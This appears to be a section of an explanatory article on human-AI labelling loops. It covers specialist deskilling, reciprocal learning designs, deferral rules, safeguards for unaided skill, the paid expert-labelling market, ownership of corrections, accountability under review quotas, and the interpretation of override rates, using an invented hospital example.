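People may get worse at whatever part of a task they stop doing, and this risk probably carries over from colonoscopy to labelling. Colonoscopy software still leaves the doctor to inspect the whole bowel, but a labelling loop that sends out only flagged scans removes the search, so it could do more harm to the specialist's skill at searching. Reviewers who outline every object or read every note keep more of that skill.

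Deskilling would also distort the hospital's audits, making the classifier seem to improve as radiologists got worse at recognising the cases it misses. The classifier finds 180 cases of disease and misses 20. If radiologists reading blind recognise 90% of the missed cases, a large audit would put the number missed at about 18 and recall at 180 / 198, or 91%. If deskilling lowers their recognition rate to 70%, the audit would put the number missed at about 14 and recall at 93%.

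A related problem, raised by Budzyń and colleagues, is that trials may overstate how much AI helps if doctors in the unaided group use it on other days, because their unaided results may be worse than those of doctors who have never used AI. A hospital that wants to know what its classifier adds should therefore record how well its radiologists read scans before introducing it.

### Reciprocal human-machine learning

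A labelling loop can also be designed partly to help the specialist learn. In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues (2023) describe a design in which an expert and a classifier repeatedly exchange feedback on a classification task and both learn from it. The idea draws on research into how two people learn from each other. *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, a position paper on the approach, also cites Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts in pairs, as an inspiration.

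Te'eni and colleagues built the design into a system called Fusion, which classifies text messages. They developed it with subject experts through two case studies of online forums, one on drug trafficking and the other on hacker attacks.

An expert and a classifier could each learn from the other. Suppose a forum message offers "fresh snow, worldwide delivery", and the classifier labels it harmless. The expert corrects the label, and the classifier learns a slang term. In the next batch, the classifier labels several messages as drug trafficking because they contain a word the expert has never seen. She reads them, notices that the word always appears next to prices and quantities, and concludes that it is a new code name. An ordinary labelling loop would let the classifier learn from the expert, but she can learn from the classifier only if the software shows her why it chose the label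 and gives her time to investigate.

Te'eni and colleagues then ran two experiments that measured both human and machine learning over eight cycles. Most studies of labelling loops measure only the classifier's progress and treat the expert's ability as fixed.

After eight cycles, the expert might agree more closely with the classifier either because she had learned from it or because its suggestions had anchored her judgement. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give her new messages without suggestions and score her answers against adjudicated labels. They would also need a comparison group of experts who had labelled as many messages without feedback, because practice alone can improve performance. To show that the learning lasts, they would have to repeat the test after months of routine work.

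The approach also affects which cases the expert should see. *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that performance can no longer be the only criterion for dividing tasks between people and machines, because the two learn differently. The deferral rule described earlier uses only performance and cost. It could include learning by subtracting a value v for what the specialist gains from the case:

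E_model(x) > E_specialist(x) + c − v

Suppose the classifier has a 10% chance of error on a scan, the radiologist has an 8% chance, and the rule adds 0.05 for her time. The original rule leaves the scan with the classifier, because 0.10 is less than 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. If the practice is worth v = 0.04, her total falls to 0.09 and the scan goes to her. v is hard to estimate, but leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

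*What it takes to control AI by design*, from the same line of research, describes combining a stable mode with an adaptive one in which people and the AI learn from each other. A hospital could similarly review most scans in the usual way and set aside a few hours a month for cases chosen for their teaching value.

### Safeguards for unaided skill

Researchers and doctors have proposed several ways to protect unaided skill. The evidence for them is thin.

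| Safeguard | What it could do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided sessions | Keep specialists practising the whole task | Doctors who alternated between aided and unaided work, with conflicting results |
| Judging before seeing the suggestion | Make the specialist reach her own answer on each case | Effects on labels, but not on lasting skill |
| Feedback against adjudicated cases | Show specialists their own mistakes | Learning from exchanges with a classifier, over eight cycles |
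| Regular skill tests | Reveal a decline | Skill before and after AI, but not whether regular testing protects it |

*Unaided sessions* are the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with AI switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter in the same issue, recommend this for trainees. But the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI. If their unaided skill really declined, doing nearly half their work unaided did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI and showed no decline. Neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so nobody knows whether the unaided examinations helped.

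Unaided practice may work better when the specialist has a reason to pay attention. A doctor who knows she will have the software again tomorrow may treat today's examination as a worse version of the usual one. She has more reason to search carefully if she knows a colleague will check today's cases.

*Judging first*, before seeing the classifier's label, is easy to build into labelling software and exercises the specialist's judgement on every case she sees. If she sees only flagged scans, though, it doesn't exercise her ability to search. The conceptual framework in Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) includes doctors forming their own hypotheses before they consult AI, but he doesn't claim that this has been shown to improve patients' outcomes.

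*Feedback against adjudicated cases* addresses the problem that a radiologist who learns only by practice can repeat the same mistake for years. The feedback has to come from a better source than the classifier's label, or she may learn its errors. It should also include cases she got right by accepting a suggestion and cases she never flagged, because disputes are a small and unusual part of the work.

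*Skill tests* need many cases. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a radiologist's ability to find disease has fallen from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of significance, it needs about 200 diseased scans before and another 200 after. The random audit of 135 scans described earlier contains only about 27 diseased scans. The Polish study also had too few cases to tell which endoscopists had changed, since they averaged 42 unaided examinations each before AI and 34 after. The hospital could test with a bank of old adjudicated scans, half of which show disease, or combine the results of several radiologists and look for a common decline.

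Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, since a good result with AI can hide a decline in unaided skill. *Training future endoscopists* (2026), a survey of American trainees, suggests introducing AI gradually, after trainees have met a standard for finding growths without it. This is cautious, because the small study by Orzeszko and colleagues suggests that early use of AI may do no harm.

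At the hospital, one set of scans could serve several of these purposes. The radiologist already labels 135 random scans blind for the audit, which gives her practice at searching unaided. If the hospital adjudicates them and later shows her the results, she also gets feedback, including on disease that both she and the classifier missed. Combining her score with those from earlier audits tests her skill, though slowly. The main extra work is adjudicating the scans that nobody disputed.

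## How labelling loops change specialists' work and authority

A radiologist's job can change even if she keeps all her skill. As the classifier improves, she labels fewer scans and spends more time on exceptions, rules and checks. Companies that build AI models now pay other professionals by the hour for the same kind of judgement.

### From labelling every case to auditing a sample

A specialist's work in a labelling loop can pass through five stages, although many loops skip or combine some of them. The times in the table come from very different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

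| Stage | Specialist time | What the specialist decides |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling everything | 30–60 minutes for each organ in a CT scan | Every label |
| Correcting drafts | 7–13 minutes for an abdominal CT scan, against 29 by hand | Which drafts are wrong and how to fix them |
| Judging exceptions | 260 of the invented hospital's 1,000 scans | The cases that a rule sends her |
| Writing criteria | About three hours per expert for a set of 30 labels | Where one label ends and another begins |
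| Auditing | 135 blind readings per 1,000 scans, plus second readings | Whether the unreviewed labels are good enough |

The figure for labelling everything comes from *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025). In that project, a model drafted the outlines, junior radiologists flagged scans that had major discrepancies, and senior radiologists reviewed the flagged scans.

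How much time an AI draft saves depends on the method it replaces. In *IMVS* (2026), outlining an abdominal scan entirely by hand took 45 minutes, while a proficient annotator who copied and edited outlines took 29. With three existing AI tools, the task took between 7 and 13 minutes. People who already work fast may save no time. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026), senior radiologists took 14.5 seconds per lung nodule by hand and 15.0 with assistance, though assistance made their outlines slightly more accurate.

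Some teams skip the first stage. For *Merlin Plus* (2026), a model learned to outline tumours from scans and existing radiology reports, so four radiologists had drafts from the start. They finished 1,153 outlines in five months. The need for corrections can fall quickly. Annotators for *HQColon* (2025) checked 1,134 images in 215 minutes and corrected 390, but the model improved most in the first 80 minutes.

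People don't always take up the later roles when a team assigns them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves and comparing marks, which saves no time. Some then proposed checking only the tests that mattered most, such as those where a few missing points would make a student fail.

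Experts can achieve a lot in a few hours by writing criteria. For *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who had spent six months developing a codebook for what maths tutors say to students. Six language models matched 53.4% of the experts' labels on 4,032 remarks when using the first draft of the codebook, and 57.8% when using the finished version.

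The researchers then went back to the first draft and picked out remarks on which the models' answers differed. Each expert labelled 60 of them without seeing those answers and gave a reason for each label, which took 2.8 hours. A language model turned the labels and reasons into new rules, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. The experts had already learned from months of labelling, so the experiment doesn't show that someone new to the data could do as well.

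### The market for expert judgement

A developer can check automatically whether a computer program runs, but legal memos and treatment plans have no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging them. A lawyer might write a difficult request, an ideal answer and a rubric listing the points a good answer must contain. Training can then reward a model for each point its answer covers.

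The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the AI training-data business for The Verge and New York Magazine. His March 2026 article, *You Could Be Next*, later appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Many of his interviewees worked for Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers and changed direction when AI developers kept asking it for people who could produce training data. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that Mercor was paying over $4 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also runs a platform with about 3,000 experts, according to *Xpertbench* (2026).

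| Work | Hourly pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Condensed-matter physicists | Up to $170 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| All work at Mercor | $110 | Reported average, October 2026 |
| Finance, weather, energy and other specialists | $140 | Average that one research team paid |
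| Law, medicine and finance | $24 to $300 | Lowest- and highest-paying platforms, December 2026 |

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the advertised October rates, citing Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives the Mercor average, and *LEAF* (2026) reports what its team paid 47 specialists. The range between platforms comes from *The AI Training Rate Card*, which uses the job board AITraining.jobs' own data.

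High hourly rates don't guarantee a good income. If Mercor pays 30,000 people $4 million a day, each gets an average of about $930 a week, or eight to nine hours' work at $110 an hour. This rough estimate suggests that many contractors work part-time or irregularly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) finds that over 1,000 professionals on another platform, micro1, earned more per hour than in their main jobs, but an hourly comparison leaves out the gaps between projects. Most data workers earn far less. A researcher's account published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes specialist tasks at A$400–800 an hour as rare, while most of the workers interviewed did general tasks for as little as A$6 a day.

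Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became harder and paid less as they went on. One retail specialist's time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help her write questions that chatbots couldn't answer. A television writer who was afraid of losing his place stopped the timer and finished his tasks unpaid. Time limits like these also harm buyers, who may get chatbot output when they are paying for a specialist's judgement.

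Mercor abruptly closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and offered them work on another, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Futurism's *Short Changed*.

The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI. Handshake, a careers platform that has moved into training data, presents its programme as preparing people for an economy that AI is changing.

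### Evidence that loops displace specialists

Some contractors believe they are training their replacements, and Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, has come close to agreeing. He said that buying a firm that simulates workplace software would remove an obstacle to "automating everything that people do". This is a statement of intent, and evidence of what has happened so far is more limited.

Individual labelling tasks can disappear quickly. According to *Human Resources Director*, Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, told a Wall Street Journal podcast in June 2026 that a model no longer needed her corrections after about a week. But she was correcting its Portuguese and creative writing, so her account doesn't show that the model could do a speech pathologist's job.

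Other contractors lost their previous work to AI before they started labelling. The television writer learned that his former employer was drafting episodes with ChatGPT, and a tutor said his company had replaced him with a chatbot. Dzieza looked for people who do data work, so their stories can't show how common such losses are in any profession.

Demand for specialist labelling has meanwhile grown. *Human Resources Director* reports that Handshake's annualised revenue rose from $550 million at the start of 2026 to over $1 billion in April. The market is expanding even though one person's corrections can become unnecessary within a week, because developers move on to tasks their models still do badly.

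Breast screening has some of the best workload data. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 examinations, that is 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%, close to the 44% the trial reported.

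The trial tested a finished classifier, but a labelling loop that worked as well could save as much reading. Screening programmes are short of radiologists, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that their workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. The time saved could go towards that work first, so 44% less reading wouldn't mean that 44% of radiologists lost their jobs.

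The savings reported for legal document review, video checking and cell labelling are measured per case, so they don't establish whether specialists' total work falls. A law firm that can search a collection with a tenth of the reading might employ fewer reviewers or search more collections. Researchers would have to follow employment and caseloads over several years to find out which happens.

### Who owns a correction

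When a radiologist corrects scan 412, the hospital can go on using her correction after she leaves. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, call this expertise capture. They trace an example from customer support, in which a worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship:

1. The software logs both replies.
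2. A quality team turns the worker's reply into a model answer, which the assistant can look up in similar cases.
3. The two replies also become a training example showing which one is better.
4. Engineers use such examples to train an add-on to the assistant.
5. The add-on becomes part of the next assistant.

Anyone can find and delete the log entry for a worker's correction if it carries the worker's name and the company has kept track of the copies. In a trained model, the correction exists only as a small change spread across the model's weights. Nobody can reliably remove one person's contribution without retraining, and deleting the log entry may not affect later models.

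Ekelhart and colleagues leave the legal questions open and don't claim that the worker simply owns the correction. The employer paid for the work, and the example may contain a client's secrets. But neither side can enforce a claim to something that nobody can separate out. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore recommend recording who contributed what at the time, storing general know-how apart from confidential material, and agreeing on an exit procedure that the software can carry out. With scan 412, the radiologist could take the rule about stable shadows with her while the scans stayed at the hospital.

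Without such an agreement, specialists have a reason to withhold their reasoning. A radiologist who expects the hospital to use her explanations to replace her could still click "no disease" on a scan but stop explaining why. Her labels would look the same, but the hospital would have no explanations to turn into new rules.

### Who may decide, and who answers for a mistake

Specialists who can override labels have only a small part of the authority over a labelling loop. A radiologist may be able to change the label on any scan in her queue but have no say in the threshold, the codebook or the length of the queue, which affect many more labels.

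The tutoring study shows how experts' authority over the codebook can conflict with performance. When the experts approved or edited rules that a language model had proposed, the resulting codebooks did about as well as the first draft, at 52.0% and 53.7%. The best codebook came from experts only labelling and explaining cases, after which a language model wrote the rules without asking them to approve the text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts spent only 53 minutes editing. A hospital could reasonably use the more accurate method to draft its rules and still require a radiologist to approve them.

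People should be responsible for mistakes in proportion to the power they actually had. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold low, a manager gives the radiologist four hours for 260 flagged scans, and she accepts a false alarm. The record shows her name, but she had only 55 seconds per scan. If a proper reading takes three minutes, she needed 13 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, under which responsibility belongs to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The manager who set the quota fits that description better than the radiologist.

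If the reviewer has less time than a competent person needs, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends treating the decision as automated, within set limits, instead of sending it to a review queue. The hospital would give the radiologist the 80 scans she has time for and record the other 180 as unreviewed. Engineers would then know not to train on the unreviewed scans as if a specialist had checked them.

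Whether a specialist can refuse a quota depends on their position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding a model must not harm a reviewer's career, even where managers measure throughput, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that reviewers need enough time to use their authority. An employed radiologist can at least appeal to colleagues and professional standards. Contractors have much less protection. At Mercor, those who couldn't keep up lost their places on projects, according to Dzieza. In 2025 The Guardian described a rater of Google's AI answers who had 15 minutes, down from 30, to read, fact-check and grade about 500 words. The American union CWA argues that data workers must be able to organise without fear of breaking their non-disclosure agreements.

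### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Managers often have only the override rate to show whether review is working. If e is again the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that the specialist catches and f the share of its correct labels that she rejects, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Very different combinations of reviewer behaviour and model quality can produce the same override rate. The table shows three invented radiologists who each review 1,000 labels and override 20. The first is careful and has a good model. The second accepts almost everything from a poor model. The third has a good model but rejects 20 labels at random, perhaps because her manager expects some overrides. The table assumes that all three label correctly when they work without seeing the model's labels.

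| | Careful | Passive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Labels overridden | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong labels after review | 0 | 180 | 30 |
| Planted errors she catches | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Accepted labels she changes on a blind repeat | 0% | 18% | 1% |
| Overrides she reverses on a blind repeat | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Planted errors distinguish the careful radiologist from the other two. A blind repeat, in which a radiologist labels some of the same scans again weeks later without the suggestion, can tell those two apart. The passive radiologist disagrees with many labels she accepted, and the random one disagrees with her own overrides. The hospital therefore needs to repeat both accepted and overridden cases. Real results would be less clear, because specialists are inconsistent and their unaided skill may have declined.

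An easier check is to compare the override rate with the model's error rate from a blind audit. At the invented hospital, 31% of flagged scans are false alarms, so a radiologist who overrides only 5% of flags must be missing at least five-sixths of the false alarms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says an operator who never overrides a model with a known error rate isn't reviewing at all. This is too strict for short queues, because a good model may make no errors in them.

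*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a high override rate isn't proof of good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. Making the rate a target would be worse than ignoring it, because the easiest way to meet the target is to behave like the third radiologist.

### Whether loops spread expertise or use it up

The strongest case for spreading expertise starts from the shortage of specialists. In MASAI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while doing 44% less reading. That is about 175 readings per cancer instead of 400. If the saving held elsewhere, the same radiologists could screen nearly 80% more women. Specialists' knowledge can also help less experienced colleagues directly. In a study of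 more than 5,000 customer-support workers, cited by Ekelhart and colleagues, an assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by an average of 15%, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

The strongest counterargument is that labelling loops use up expertise without replacing it. Today's specialists learned by labelling ordinary cases, which are the first cases a classifier takes over. The tutoring study needed less than three hours from each of its two experts because both had already spent months reading transcripts and arguing about them. If the next project starts with the three-hour method, its experts may never gain that experience. A classifier can reuse old judgements for years, but new diseases and equipment require new judgements from specialists.

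Lower pay could also reduce the number of new specialists. Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied how the heads of five data companies talked about expertise on 29 podcasts. In a Rutgers University account of the study, Wolfe asks what will happen to expert careers if AI can reproduce expert ability cheaply. Fewer people might then spend ten years training as radiologists, even if hospitals still needed them to write codebooks and audit classifiers.

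The evidence for the benefits is stronger so far, because a randomised trial and a large workplace study measured them directly. The loss of future specialists is a prediction. Studies of deskilling have had mixed results, and there are no data yet on recruitment. A shortage would take much longer to appear than the benefits, because a hospital that trains fewer radiologists this year will not run short of senior ones for a decade or more.
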